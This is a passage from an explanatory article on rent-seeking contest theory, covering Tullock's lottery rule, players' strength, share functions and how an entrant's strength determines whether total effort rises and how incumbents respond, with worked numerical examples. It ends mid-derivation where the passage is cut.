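# How an entrant's strength determines its effect on total contest effort

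## The contest model and the strength of a contestant

In economics, a contest is a game in which players spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and the losers do not get their spending back. Examples include political parties buying election advertising, litigants paying lawyers, firms racing for a patent and cities bidding for the Olympic Games. A long-standing question is how a new rival changes the players' total effort. Total effort can rise or stay the same, and the newcomer can drive out weaker rivals, depending mainly on how strong the newcomer is compared with the existing players. This also matters for AI policy because theft or copying of an AI developer's technology can bring new competitors into the race to build advanced systems.

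The theory grew out of attempts in the 1950s and 1960s to measure how much monopolies cost society. The estimates were tiny, with two for the United States putting the loss at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, recalls the explanation he proposed in 1967. A firm that can gain a monopoly profit of $100 will, if it must, invest $99 to get it, so its accounts show a profit of only $1. Anne Krueger published essentially the same theory in 1974 and named the activity rent-seeking. A "rent" is the extra income that a privilege such as an import licence brings its holder.

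Tullock set out the formal model, with identical players, in his 1980 essay "Efficient Rent Seeking". Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, let contenders value the prize differently and found that this discourages those with low valuations from taking part. They used this result to explain why so few groups actively lobby for a given favour, and why those groups spend so little compared with what it is worth. Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, solved Tullock's model for any number of players who differ in valuation or ability. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, fully described the model's equilibrium for unequal valuations.

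### Tullock's rule

Write y for a player's effort, meaning its effective input, the quantity that counts towards winning. Total effort, Y, is the sum of these inputs over all players. In the simplest version of Tullock's rule, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total effort:

p = y / Y

In a lottery, a player's chance of winning is their share of the tickets bought. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010), a set of exercises for law students, has Alan buying A tickets and Bob buying B. If A is 30 and B is 20, Alan has a 60 percent chance of winning, and neither player gets his money back. Economists call this version the lottery contest. Tullock's general rule raises each player's spending to a power r, which governs how decisive a lead in spending is, and the lottery contest is the case r = 1. The all-pay auction is the extreme case, in which the highest spender wins for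 certain. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) analysed the all-pay auction and contrasted it with Tullock's contest, where spending determines only the probabilities of winning.

An important assumption of the lottery rule is that, if existing players' efforts stay the same, a new player reduces each of their chances of winning by the same proportion. Suppose two players supply efforts of 3 and 2, so their chances are 60 and 40 percent. If a third player supplies 5 and the first two do not change their efforts, their chances halve to 30 and 20 percent.

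*The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, reports a proof by Stergios Skaperdas that rules of this family follow from five properties. Corchón finds one of them debatable, that a newcomer lowers every rival's chance of winning in the same proportion. His counterexample is a league of three teams. Team 1 does better than Team 2 whenever they meet, but its results against Team 3 are erratic. Half the time it loses both matches against Team 3 and Team 2 takes the title, and otherwise it wins both and takes the title itself. Teams 1 and 2 are therefore equally likely to finish top, whereas Team 1 would always do so if Team 3 were not in the league. The lottery rule cannot reproduce this shift in their relative chances. The rule fits best where all the players compete on one common measure, such as votes or the quality of a bid.

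### Strength

Let a player value the prize at V and pay c for each unit of effort. Its expected payoff is the value of the prize times the chance of winning, less the cost of its effort:

V × y/Y − c × y

Dividing the whole expression by c changes the units but not the choice of effort that makes it largest. What remains is

v × y/Y − y, where v = V/c

A player's strength, v, is the value it puts on the prize divided by its cost per unit of effort. A player can be strong because it values the prize highly or because its unit cost is low, and both have the same effect on how much effort it supplies. A player that values the prize at 20 and has a unit cost of 2 has a strength of 10, and supplies exactly as much effort as one that values the prize at 10 and has a unit cost of 1.

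Authors express strength in different ways. In Cornes and Hartley's *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (2001), all players compete for one prize, R, and a player's efficiency, a, is the amount of effort it gets from each unit of resources. Its cost per unit of effort is then 1/a and its strength is aR. Corchón uses the reciprocal, c/V, so a low number means a strong player. He also shows that a bias in the rules can change a player's strength. If a jury counts a player's effort at double weight, its strength doubles. The term "strength" is not standard either. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) uses it only for a player's returns to effort, and calls the value the player puts on the prize "motivation".

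The model also assumes that players choose their efforts at the same time and care only about their average gain, not about risk. The value of the prize does not depend on anyone's effort, and each player's cost per unit of effort is constant.

### From the best response to the share function

The effort that is best for each player depends on the efforts of the others. Game theorists handle this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Finding one starts with each player's best response, the effort that gives it the highest payoff when its rivals' efforts are fixed.

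Let E be the combined effort of the rivals, so that Y = y + E. The player wants to make v × y/(y + E) − y as large as possible. A little more effort raises the first term at the rate vE/(y + E)², and it costs 1 per unit. As y grows the gain shrinks while the cost stays the same, so the best point is where they are equal:

(y + E)² = vE

y = √(vE) − E

When E is as large as v or larger, this expression is zero or negative, and the player does best to supply nothing.

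The formula implies that a player of strength 10 supplies about 2.16 when its rivals supply 1 in total. Its supply peaks at 2.5 when rivals also supply 2.5, then falls to about 2.07 when they supply 5, about 0.94 when they supply 8, and zero when they supply 10. Because the best response rises and then falls, it is awkward to work with when there are many unequal players, whose response curves must all be consistent with one another.

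Cornes and Hartley get round the difficulty by asking a slightly different question. Instead of starting from the rivals' effort, start from the total. If total effort in equilibrium is Y, how much of it must come from this player? The condition above already contains the answer. Its left side is Y², and E on the right side is Y − y, so

Y² = v(Y − y)

y = Y − Y²/v

Cornes and Hartley call this the replacement function. Take the player's own contribution out of a total of Y, and its best response is to put back exactly the amount that is missing. Dividing by Y turns the contribution into a share of the total:

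s = 1 − Y/v, or zero if that is negative

This is the share function. It is a straight line that starts near 1 when total effort is close to zero and falls to zero at Y = v. A player's share of total effort is also its chance of winning, so the line gives both at each level of total effort. If total effort is 4, a player of strength 10 supplies 60 percent of it, or 2.4. Its rivals then supply 1.6, and the best response to 1.6 is √16 − 1.6, which is 2.4.

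The line meets zero at the player's dropout point, the level of total effort at which the player stops taking part. In the lottery contest, this point equals the player's strength, V/c. If the others together supply Y, a small first unit of effort gives the player a chance of winning of about 1/Y, which is worth V/Y, and costs c. The unit is worthwhile only if V/Y is greater than c, or equivalently if Y is less than V/c. Beyond that level, even the first unit brings an expected loss, and later units add less to the chance of winning than the first.

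### Equilibrium and the active players

In equilibrium the players' shares of total effort Y must add up to one. When Y is very low, every share is close to 1, so with two or more players the sum is too high. As Y grows, the sum falls continuously to zero, so it equals one at a single value of Y, which is the equilibrium total. Cornes and Hartley use this fact to prove that the lottery contest has exactly one Nash equilibrium. The approach reduces a problem with one unknown per player to a problem with a single unknown. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), which studies how hard equilibria are to compute in more general contests, relies on the same reduction.

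Suppose m players are active, meaning that they spend a positive amount. Their shares are 1 − Y/v for each one's own v. Adding them up gives m − Y × Σ(1/v), where Σ(1/v) stands for the sum of the reciprocals of the active players' strengths. Setting this equal to one and solving for Y gives

Y = (m − 1) / Σ(1/v)

Each active player then supplies y = Y(1 − Y/v).

If two players each have strength 10, the reciprocals of their strengths add up to 1/10 + 1/10 = 0.2, and m − 1 is 1, so total effort Y is 1/0.2 = 5. Each player's share is 1 − 5/10, or one half, so each supplies 2.5. Each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 10 × 0.5 − 2.5 = 2.5 in units of its own cost. Neither can do better by changing its effort alone. Raising its effort to 3 would increase a player's chance of winning to 3/5.5 but reduce its expected payoff to about 2.45, and cutting its effort to 2 would reduce the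 payoff to about 2.44.

The formula adds up the reciprocals of the players' strengths, so weak active players affect it more than they would affect an ordinary average. Players of strength 15 and 5 have the same average strength as two players of strength 10, but their total effort is 1/(1/15 + 1/5) = 3.75, compared with 5 for the equal pair. In the unequal pair, the stronger player supplies three quarters of the effort.

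The formula can be used only if one already knows which players are active. At any given total effort, a stronger player has a larger share than a weaker one, so if a player is active, everyone stronger is active too. Finding the active players therefore only requires finding the weakest one. At least two players are active. If nobody exerted effort, any player could win the whole prize with a tiny effort. If only one player did, it would keep reducing its effort towards zero, which would give another player a reason to enter.

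The procedure for finding the active players starts with the two strongest and computes their total effort. It then compares that total with the strength of the next strongest player. If the player's strength is higher, the total is below that player's dropout point, so the procedure adds the player and recomputes the total. If the player's strength is equal or lower, the procedure stops, because at that total the shares of the players already on the list add up to one and every remaining player's share is zero. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) states essentially this procedure, while Corchón starts from the full list and removes the weakest players until all the rest can be active. Both methods give the same list because there is only one equilibrium.

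Four players with strengths of 12, 6, 5 and 3 make a convenient example.

- The two strongest alone: 1/12 + 1/6 = 0.25, so Y = 1/0.25 = 4. The third player's strength is 5, which is above 4, so it joins.
- The three strongest: 0.25 + 1/5 = 0.45, so Y = 2/0.45 ≈ 4.44. The fourth player's strength is 3, which is below 4.44, so it stays out.

| Strength | Share of total effort | Effort |
|---|---|---|
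| 12 | 63.0% | 2.80 |
| 6 | 25.9% | 1.15 |
| 5 | 11.1% | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The formula gives a total for any list of players, even one that includes a player who would exert no effort, so we have to identify the active players before using it. If we include all four players, the reciprocals of their strengths add up to about 0.783 and Y is 3/0.783, or about 3.83. The player of strength 3 would then have a share of 1 − 3.83/3, which is negative, and no player can supply negative effort.

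### Total effort and total spending

Total spending, X, is the resources that all players use up, calculated by multiplying each player's effort by its unit cost and adding the results. It always equals total effort when every player's unit cost is 1, but generally differs from it otherwise.

Total effort can differ from total spending. Suppose one of the two equal players above values the prize at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort, while the other values it at 20 and pays 2. Both have a strength of 10, so each still supplies 2.5 units of effort and total effort is still 5. But the first spends 2.5 and the second spends 5, so total spending is 7.5.

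Cornes and Hartley insist on distinguishing total spending, X, from total effort because the rent-seeking literature began with the question of how much of a prize's value contestants use up in competing for it, which is a question about spending. Total spending also measures how much money a tariff draws into lobbying. Total effort is a better guide to how much useful research a patent race produces, since an efficient laboratory gets more done with the same budget. (Their paper instead uses "effort" for what a player spends and "input" for what counts towards winning.) Adding a very strong player can raise one total while lowering the other.

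## How strong an entrant must be to raise total effort

In the lottery contest, each entrant adds a share function to the sum that must equal one in equilibrium. A share function is never negative, so entry cannot reduce this sum, and total effort therefore never falls. Whether total effort rises depends on how the entrant's strength compares with the incumbents' total effort before entry.

### The participation threshold

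Total effort is Y₀ before entry and Y₁ after. The incumbents' shares add up to one at Y₀. The entrant's strength, v, is also its dropout point.

If v is no greater than Y₀, the entrant's share at Y₀ is zero. The shares still add up to one, so Y₀ is still an equilibrium total. The lottery contest has only one equilibrium, so the entrant exerts no effort and the incumbents don't change theirs.

If v is greater than Y₀, the entrant's share at Y₀ is positive and the shares add up to more than one. Shares shrink as total effort grows, so the sum can return to one only at a higher total. The rise also has a limit. At a total of v the entrant's share is zero, and the incumbents' shares add up to less than one because v is above Y₀. The new equilibrium must therefore lie between Y₀ and v:

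Y₀ < Y₁ < v

Because Y₁ is below v, the entrant has a positive share, so it is active. An entrant takes part whenever its strength exceeds the incumbents' total effort, Y₀, and any entrant that takes part raises total effort.

In the lottery contest, an entrant cannot lower total effort, even if it is strong enough to drive weaker incumbents out. An incumbent drops out only when total effort rises to its strength. If total effort fell below Y₀, every active incumbent would have a larger share than before, and their shares alone would add up to more than one, which is impossible.

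Matros (2006), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, proved the result for players who value the prize differently. He found that adding a player increases rent dissipation, the amount players spend competing for the prize, and lowers each existing player's chance of winning. Rent dissipation equals total effort here because his players differ only in their valuations. The chances fall because an active incumbent's share function gives it a 1 − Y/v chance of winning, which shrinks as Y grows. Matros also found that an individual player's spending can go up or down, which the next section explains.

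By the same argument, removing an active player lowers total effort because it takes a positive share out of the sum, while removing an inactive player has no effect on it.

At any given total, a player with a higher v has a larger share, so a stronger entrant raises total effort by more than a weaker one does. Likewise, when a player already in the contest finds a more efficient way to compete, total effort rises if its new strength is above Y₀. If its new strength is still at or below Y₀, the player stays inactive and total effort does not change.

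### One field, four possible entrants

Take three incumbents with strengths of 10, 10 and 6. The two strongest alone would supply 1/(1/10 + 1/10) = 5. The third player's strength is above 5, so it joins, and total effort is

Y₀ = 2 / (1/10 + 1/10 + 1/6) = 2 / 0.3667 ≈ 5.45

Each of the two strong incumbents has a 45.5 percent chance of winning, and the weak one has a 9.1 percent chance. A fourth player then enters.

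- Strength 4: this is below 5.45, so the player stays out and total effort remains 5.45.
- Strength 6: this is above 5.45, so the player takes part. Total effort is 3/(0.3667 + 1/6) = 3/0.5333 ≈ 5.63. Both players of strength 6 are still above the total, so all four are active.
- Strength 10: the three players of strength 10 alone supply 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67. This is above 6, so the weak incumbent drops out.
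- Strength 20: the entrant and the two incumbents of strength 10 supply 2/(1/20 + 1/10 + 1/10) = 2/0.25 = 8.00. The weak incumbent drops out here too.

| Entrant's strength | Total effort | Change | Entrant's chance of winning | Strengths of the active players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.45 | 0 | 0 | 10, 10, 6 |
| 6 | 5.63 | +0.17 | 6.3% | 10, 10, 6, 6 |
| 10 | 6.67 | +1.21 | 33.3% | 10, 10, 10 |
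| 20 | 8.00 | +2.55 | 60.0% | 20, 10, 10 |

The weak incumbent leaves when the entrant's strength reaches 7.5. At that point the four-player formula gives a total effort of 3/(0.3667 + 1/7.5) = 6, which equals the weak incumbent's strength. The formula for the other three players gives the same total, 2/(0.2 + 1/7.5) = 6. The weak incumbent's effort has already shrunk to zero by then, so its departure causes no sudden drop in the total.

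Total effort always stays below the strength of the second-strongest player, which limits how far even a very strong entrant can raise it. An entrant of strength 100 would bring total effort to 2/0.21, or about 9.52, and no entrant could bring it to 10. At a total of 10 both strong incumbents would have dropped out, and the entrant, left alone, would have no reason to keep supplying effort. Raising the entrant's strength from 10 to 20 adds 1.33 to the total, whereas raising it from 20 to 100 adds only 1.52.

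### Why the gain starts from zero

Total effort does not jump when the entrant's strength crosses the threshold. The new total lies between Y₀ and v, so the gain is smaller than the amount by which the entrant's strength exceeds the threshold. For an entrant just above the threshold, the first unit of effort is barely worth its cost and later units are worth less, so the entrant supplies very little.

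The exact gain is easy to find as long as no incumbent drops out. With m active incumbents, the formula from the previous section gives

Y₁ − Y₀ = Y₀(v − Y₀) / ((m − 1)v + Y₀)

When v is only slightly above Y₀, the denominator is about m × Y₀ and the gain is about (v − Y₀)/m. The example has three active incumbents, so total effort rises by about a third of the amount by which the entrant's strength exceeds Y₀. An entrant of strength 5.5 is 0.045 above the threshold and adds 0.015 to total effort.

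A weak entrant has little to gain from the contest. An active player with strength v and share s has an expected payoff of vs − sY = s(v − Y), where Y is total effort. Since v − Y equals vs, the payoff is v × s². The entrant of strength 6 expects to gain 6 × 0.0625², or about 0.02, while an entrant of strength 10 expects 1.11 and one of strength 20 expects 7.2.

This matters if joining the contest has a fixed cost, such as building a laboratory or hiring a legal team, which the lottery model leaves out. Suppose the incumbents have already paid theirs and a newcomer must pay 0.1, in the same units as its effort. It will then enter only if v × s² is at least 0.1, which in this field requires a strength of about 6.6 instead of 5.45. An entrant of that strength raises total effort from 5.45 to 5.79. A small fixed cost thus keeps out the entrants that would have added least, so total effort jumps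 at the new threshold instead of rising smoothly from the old one.

### How the incumbents set the threshold

If m incumbents all have strength u, their reciprocals add up to m/u, and total effort is

Y₀ = (m − 1) / (m/u) = u × (m − 1)/m

To raise total effort, an entrant therefore needs more than (m − 1)/m of the incumbents' strength. If everyone values the prize equally, strength depends only on unit cost, and the entrant's unit cost must be less than m/(m − 1) times the incumbents'.

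| Equal incumbents of strength 10 | Total effort before entry | Share of their strength an entrant must exceed | Its unit cost must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.00 | one half | 2.00 times theirs |
| 3 | 6.67 | two thirds | 1.50 times theirs |
| 5 | 8.00 | four fifths | 1.25 times theirs |
| 10 | 9.00 | nine tenths | 1.11 times theirs |

With two incumbents, a newcomer whose effort costs 80 percent more than theirs still takes part and raises total effort, but with five, even a newcomer whose effort costs only 30 percent more stays out.

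Cornes and Hartley approach the same fact from the incumbents' side, asking how many players of the strongest type it takes to shut out everyone else. If the strongest type has strength u and the next type has strength w, it takes at least u/(u − w). With strengths of 10 and 6 this is 2.5, so three strong players are enough. With strengths of 10 and 9 it takes ten, at which point total effort equals the weaker type's dropout point. A slightly weaker player can therefore take part in a contest with a few strong rivals but drop out when there are many.

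When incumbents differ in strength, the threshold can be far below the leader's strength, because total effort depends on how hard the leader's rivals make it compete. Suppose the incumbents have strengths of 20 and 2. Total effort is 1/(1/20 + 1/2), or about 1.82, and an entrant must be stronger than this to raise it. An entrant of strength 4 changed nothing in the field of 10, 10 and 6, where it had two fifths of the leader's strength. Here it has only a fifth of the leader's strength, but it drives out the player of strength 2 and raises total effort to 1/(1/20 + 1/4), or about 3.33, an increase of 83 percent.

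An entrant's distance from the leader is therefore a poor guide to whether it will raise total effort. An entrant at least as strong as the weakest active incumbent always will, because every active incumbent's strength is above Y₀. A weaker entrant can still do so if its strength is between Y₀ and that of the weakest active incumbent. This range is narrow in the field of 10, 10 and 6, from 5.45 to 6. In the field of 20 and 2, it is from 1.82 to 2.

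### Why many weak entrants cannot replace a strong one

Suppose several players of the same strength, v, enter together. If v is at or below Y₀, each has a share of zero at Y₀, so their combined share is also zero. A thousand entrants of strength 4 leave total effort at 5.45, just as one does.

If v is above Y₀, the entrants raise total effort, but no number of them can raise it to v. At a total of v, each entrant's share is zero and the incumbents' shares add up to less than one, so the equilibrium total must be below v. Cornes and Hartley use this property to study very large contests among players with the same dropout point. Because the total cannot pass that point, each player's contribution becomes tiny as the number of players grows.

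If n entrants of strength 6 join a field with strengths 10, 10 and 6, total effort is (n + 2)/(0.3667 + n/6), which rises toward a ceiling of 6 as n grows.

| Number of entrants of strength 6 | Total effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.63 |
| 2 | 5.71 |
| 5 | 5.83 |
| 10 | 5.90 |
| 100 | 5.99 |

The total approaches 6 and never reaches it. A single entrant of strength 10 brings it to 6.67.

We can also use the share functions to find how many weaker entrants it takes to match a strong one, when that is possible. At a total of 6.67, an entrant of strength 10 has a share of 1 − 6.67/10, or one third. To produce the same total, a group of weaker entrants must have a combined share of one third at 6.67. A player of strength 8 has a share of one sixth at that total, so two are enough. A player of strength 7 has a share of 1/21, so it takes seven. A player of strength 6.67 or less has a share of zero, so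 no number of them can match the strong entrant.

| Strength of each weaker entrant | Number needed to match one entrant of strength 10 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | no number is enough |

As entrants' strength falls from 8 to 6.67, the number needed to raise total effort by the same amount grows rapidly. Entrants' combined strength is a poor guide to their effect on total effort. Five entrants of strength 6 have a combined strength of 30 and raise total effort by 0.38, while one entrant of strength 10 raises it by 1.21.

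Entrants also reduce each other's effect on total effort. An entrant of strength 6 adds 0.17 to this field's total if it enters alone. If an entrant of strength 10 has already joined, the total is 6.67 and the player of strength 6 adds nothing. The order of entry doesn't affect the final total because each set of players has only one equilibrium. Strong entrants also add less as more of them join. A second entrant of strength 10 raises the total from 6.67 to 7.5 and a third raises it to 8, but no number of them can raise it above 10.

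### The general theorem on entry

The proof above relies on the straight-line share functions of the lottery contest. Acemoglu and Jensen (2013), in *Aggregate comparative statics*, prove a much more general version of the result. They study aggregative games, in which each player's payoff depends only on its own action and on one aggregate of everyone's actions. The lottery contest is one because each player's payoff depends only on its own effort and total effort. Other examples are private contributions to a public good and Cournot's model of oligopoly, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output.

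In games of this kind, entry can reduce the aggregate. In Cournot's model, for example, total output can fall when a firm enters, because the other firms may cut back by more than the newcomer produces. Economists have good tools for games in which a player's best response always falls, or always rises, as its rivals do more. Contests belong to neither group, since a player's best response first rises and then falls as its rivals' effort grows. Before Acemoglu and Jensen, the most general results for contests were those Nti published in 1997, which covered only equilibria in which identical players all make the same choice.

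Like Cornes and Hartley's replacement function, their method starts from the aggregate and works back to each player's effort. This requires that each aggregate give only one effort level for each player, and that this level not jump as the aggregate changes. They ensure this with a condition they call local solvability. When a player's effort is the best choice given some aggregate, its marginal payoff, the gain from a little more effort, is zero. Local solvability requires the marginal payoff to move away from zero if the player's effort changes slightly while the aggregate is held fixed.

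The theorem also requires that

- each player choose from a bounded range of actions with no gaps in it;
- payoffs be smooth functions of the actions;
- any action at which a player's marginal payoff is zero be a best choice for it;
- the marginal payoff be zero even when the best choice is at the edge of the range, such as zero effort.

The last requirement would be a problem for contests, where a weak player's best choice is often zero effort with a negative marginal payoff. Acemoglu and Jensen show that the requirement is unnecessary when each player chooses a single number and the marginal payoff always falls in the thought experiment above. They call this stronger condition uniform local solvability.

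Under these conditions, entry never lowers the aggregate, and it raises the aggregate whenever the entrant is active. If a game has several equilibria, this holds for both the smallest and the largest equilibrium aggregate. The lottery contest has only one equilibrium, so the two are the same.

For contests, the main condition becomes a comparison of two curves. Let x be a player's activity, such as hours of lobbying, h(x) the effort it produces and c(x) what it costs. The condition is

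h″(x)/h′(x) ≤ c″(x)/c′(x)

where one prime stands for the slope of a curve and two for the rate at which the slope changes. The effort curve may not bend upwards more sharply than the cost curve, in proportion to their slopes. In the lottery contest both curves are straight lines, so both sides are zero and the condition holds. It also holds if extra activity produces less and less effort at a constant unit cost. It can even hold when extra activity produces more and more effort, as long as the cost rises fast enough. If h(x) is eᵏˣ and c(x) is eˡˣ, for example, the two sides are k and l, and the condition requires only that l be at least k. It fails if effort grows faster than activity while the unit cost stays constant, which is what happens when Tullock's exponent r is above 1. A later section takes up that case.

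The result allows players to have different valuations, cost curves and effort curves, so it does not require the simplification used in the examples here, which describe each player by a single strength. Because the result is this general, it does not give a simple formula for the threshold.

The 2013 theorem requires smooth payoffs, which excludes the classical Tullock contest, because payoffs there jump as soon as total effort rises above zero. Jensen (2015), in *Existence, Uniqueness, and Comparative Statics in Contests*, extends the theorem to this contest by showing that no equilibrium can have total effort near zero. When total effort is that low, the efforts that players would choose add up to more than the total. In the field of 10, 10 and 6, the shares at a total of 0.1 add up to 2.96, but in equilibrium they must add up to one. The jump therefore lies outside the range where an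 equilibrium can occur, and the theorem applies within that range.

### Variations that move or remove the threshold

Jensen also covers contests that may end without a winner, such as patent races, where every laboratory may fail. He describes this outcome as a win for "the house", which is like an extra rival that supplies a fixed effort, K. A player then takes part only if its strength is above K + Y, where Y is the players' total effort.

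Suppose that K is 1 in the field of 10, 10 and 6, and write Z for K + Y. The three players' shares of Z are 1 − Z/v for each one's strength, and the house has a share of 1/Z. Together they must add up to one:

3 − 0.3667Z + 1/Z = 1

The solution is Z ≈ 5.92, so the players' own total effort is about 4.92, down from 5.45 without the house. The threshold for an entrant nevertheless rises from 5.45 to 5.92, so an entrant of strength 5.7 would take part in the ordinary lottery contest but not in this one. Entry still never lowers total effort.

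The threshold also depends on the curve relating spending to effort. Cornes and Hartley show that, when extra spending produces less and less effort, a player's dropout point is the value of the prize times the effort that the first unit of spending produces. An entrant then needs a dropout point above the incumbents' total effort, as in the lottery contest. If the first tiny unit is infinitely productive, as in Tullock's rule with an exponent below 1, there is no dropout point, and even the weakest entrant exerts some effort. Cornes and Hartley consider this implausible because it seems to deny that resources are scarce. They suggest a slightly different curve with a finite initial slope, which restores the threshold.

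A more important assumption for applications is that the entrant does not change the incumbents' strengths. The proof adds the entrant's share function to the sum of the incumbents' share functions and leaves theirs unchanged. If entry also makes the prize less valuable, for example because the winner of a market expects the losers to imitate its product, every incumbent's share function shifts down and total effort can fall.

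In the example, if the prize loses the same percentage of its value for every player, including the entrant, all strengths and total effort fall by that percentage. An entrant of strength 10 raises total effort from 5.45 to 6.67, so a loss of about 18 percent in the prize's value would cancel the gain. An entrant of strength 6 raises the total only to 5.63, so a loss of about 3 percent would be enough. The gain from an entrant just above the threshold could therefore easily disappear if its arrival lowered the prize's value even slightly.

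## How incumbents respond: working harder, easing off or dropping out

When an entrant of strength 10 joins incumbents of strengths 10, 10 and 6, it supplies 2.22 units of effort, but total effort rises by only 1.21 because the incumbents cut theirs by 1.01. In other fields, an incumbent works harder when a newcomer enters. Its response depends mainly on its share of total effort.

### The half-share rule

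In the lottery contest, an active player of strength v supplies

y = Y − Y²/v

An incumbent's strength does not change when a rival enters, so its effort changes only because total effort, Y, changes. It makes no difference to the incumbent whether Y rose because of one strong entrant, several weaker ones, or an existing rival that found a cheaper way to compete.

As total effort Y grows from zero, the player's effort rises to a peak of v/4 at Y = v/2, then falls to zero at Y = v, where the player drops out. The player's share of the total is 1 − Y/v, which is one half at the peak. A player with more than half of the total therefore works harder when the total grows, while a player with less than half eases off.

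The slope of this curve is 1 − 2Y/v, which equals 2s − 1 for a player with share s. For each unit of a small rise in total effort, a player with an 80 percent share adds 0.6 units of effort, a player with 45 percent cuts 0.1, and a player with 10 percent cuts 0.8. Only one player can have more than half of the total, so a small rise makes at most one incumbent work harder. If nobody has more than half, every incumbent eases off.

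The turning point is one half because of how rivals' effort affects a player's gain from its own effort. The gain from each extra unit is vE/Y², where E is the rivals' combined effort and Y is total effort. When the rivals add effort, E rises, so the player has more to win from them. Y also rises, so each unit of the player's own effort is a smaller share of the total. The first effect is larger when the rivals supply less than half of the total, because an extra unit then raises E by a larger proportion than it raises Y².

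Suppose a player of strength 20 supplies 3.2 units of effort and its only rival, of strength 5, supplies 0.8. The stronger player's gain from another unit is 20 × 0.8/4² = 1, which equals the unit's cost. If rival effort rose to 0.9, the gain would be 20 × 0.9/4.1² ≈ 1.07, and more effort would be worthwhile. The weaker player's gain also starts at 5 × 3.2/4² = 1. If rival effort rose from 3.2 to 3.3, the gain would drop to 5 × 3.3/4.1² ≈ 0.98, and the weaker player would do better to cut back.

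Jensen proves the rule for the same wide class of contests as his theorem on entry. He calls a player with at least half of the total an "absolute favorite". Avinash Dixit had used "favorite" in 1987 for a player with at least an even chance in a two-player contest. The condition is harder to meet with more players, because an absolute favorite must be at least as likely to win as all the others combined. If the contest can end without a winner, the chance of that outcome is added to the other players' chances. For example, if a laboratory supplies 60 percent of the research effort in a patent race, and there is a 25 percent chance that nobody succeeds, its chance of winning is 45 percent. It is therefore not an absolute favorite, and it eases off when another laboratory enters.

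### A field with a dominant leader

The field of 20 and 5 has a total effort of 1/(1/20 + 1/5) = 4. The leader supplies 3.2, or 80 percent, and the follower 0.8.

An entrant of strength 5 raises total effort to 2/(1/20 + 1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 4.44. The leader's effort rises from 3.2 to 3.46, while the follower's falls from 0.8 to 0.49. An entrant of strength 20 makes the follower drop out, because the entrant and the leader alone would supply 1/(1/20 + 1/20) = 10, which is above the follower's dropout point. The leader's effort rises to 5, the most it would ever supply.

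| Entrant's strength | Total effort | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Entrant's effort | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 | – | 12.80 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 3.46 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 12.10 |
| 10 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 0 | 2.22 | 8.89 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 80 | 16.00 | 3.20 | 0 | 12.80 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 18.18 | 1.65 | 0 | 16.53 | 0.17 |

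The leader's extra effort only limits its losses. Against an entrant of strength 20, it works 56 percent harder, yet its chance of winning falls from 80 to 50 percent and its expected payoff from 12.8 to 5. An active player's expected payoff is v × s², where s is its chance of winning. Entry that raises total effort lowers s for every active incumbent, so each is worse off, even one that works harder.

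The table also shows that the leader's effort falls again once the entrant is stronger than 20. The half-share rule describes small rises in the total, and a large rise can carry the leader over its peak and down the other side. For a rise of any size from Y₀ to Y₁, an incumbent that stays active changes its effort by

(Y₁ − Y₀) × (1 − (Y₀ + Y₁)/v)

When entry raises total effort, an incumbent works harder if the old and new totals add up to less than its strength, and eases off if they add up to more. Jensen's proof covers only small changes, so it does not show how a favourite responds to a large one. It follows from the formula that an incumbent with half of the total or less before entry always eases off, and one that still has at least half afterwards always works harder.

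The players' strengths alone are sometimes enough to predict the leader's response. Total effort is always less than the strength of the second-strongest player, so a leader at least twice as strong as every rival, including the entrant, makes more than half of total effort both before and after entry. Such a leader works harder whenever the entrant takes part. In the field of 20 and 5, the leader therefore works harder against any entrant with a strength between 4 and 10.

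The same reasoning applies when an existing rival becomes stronger. If the follower's strength rises from 5 to 8, total effort rises to 5.71 and the leader raises its effort from 3.2 to 4.08. If the leader's strength instead rises from 20 to 40, total effort rises to 4.44 and the follower cuts its effort from 0.8 to 0.49. The follower makes the same effort when a player of strength 5 enters, because total effort is the same in both cases.

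### How much of the entrant's effort the incumbents cancel

In the field of 10, 10 and 6, each leader supplies 45.5 percent of total effort. Because no one supplies more than half, every incumbent eases off. Economists call this crowding out, since the entrant's effort partly replaces effort the incumbents would have supplied.

A near-peer is an entrant about as strong as the strongest incumbents. One with a strength of 10 contributes 2.22 in effort. The two leaders each cut their effort from 2.48 to 2.22, a combined drop of 0.51, and the player of strength 6, who had been supplying 0.50, drops out. Total effort therefore rises by 2.22 − 0.51 − 0.50 = 1.21.

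| Entrant's strength | Entrant adds | Two leaders give up | Weak incumbent gives up | Rise in total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.21 |
| 20 | 4.80 | 1.76 | 0.50 | 2.55 |

(The last row differs by 0.01 because of rounding.)

An entrant of strength 6 reduces the one weak incumbent's effort by almost four times as much as the two leaders' combined effort. This is because an incumbent's effort changes with total effort at a rate of 2s − 1, where s is the incumbent's share of the total. For each unit the total rises, a leader with a 45.5 percent share cuts its effort by about 0.09, while the weak incumbent, with 9.1 percent, cuts its effort by about 0.82.

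The slopes also show how much of a barely active entrant's effort survives. Let total effort rise by a small amount, d. Each incumbent's effort changes by (2s − 1)d. The shares of the m active incumbents add up to one before entry, so their efforts together change by (2 − m)d. The rise in the total is the entrant's effort plus this change:

d = entrant's effort + (2 − m)d

entrant's effort = (m − 1)d

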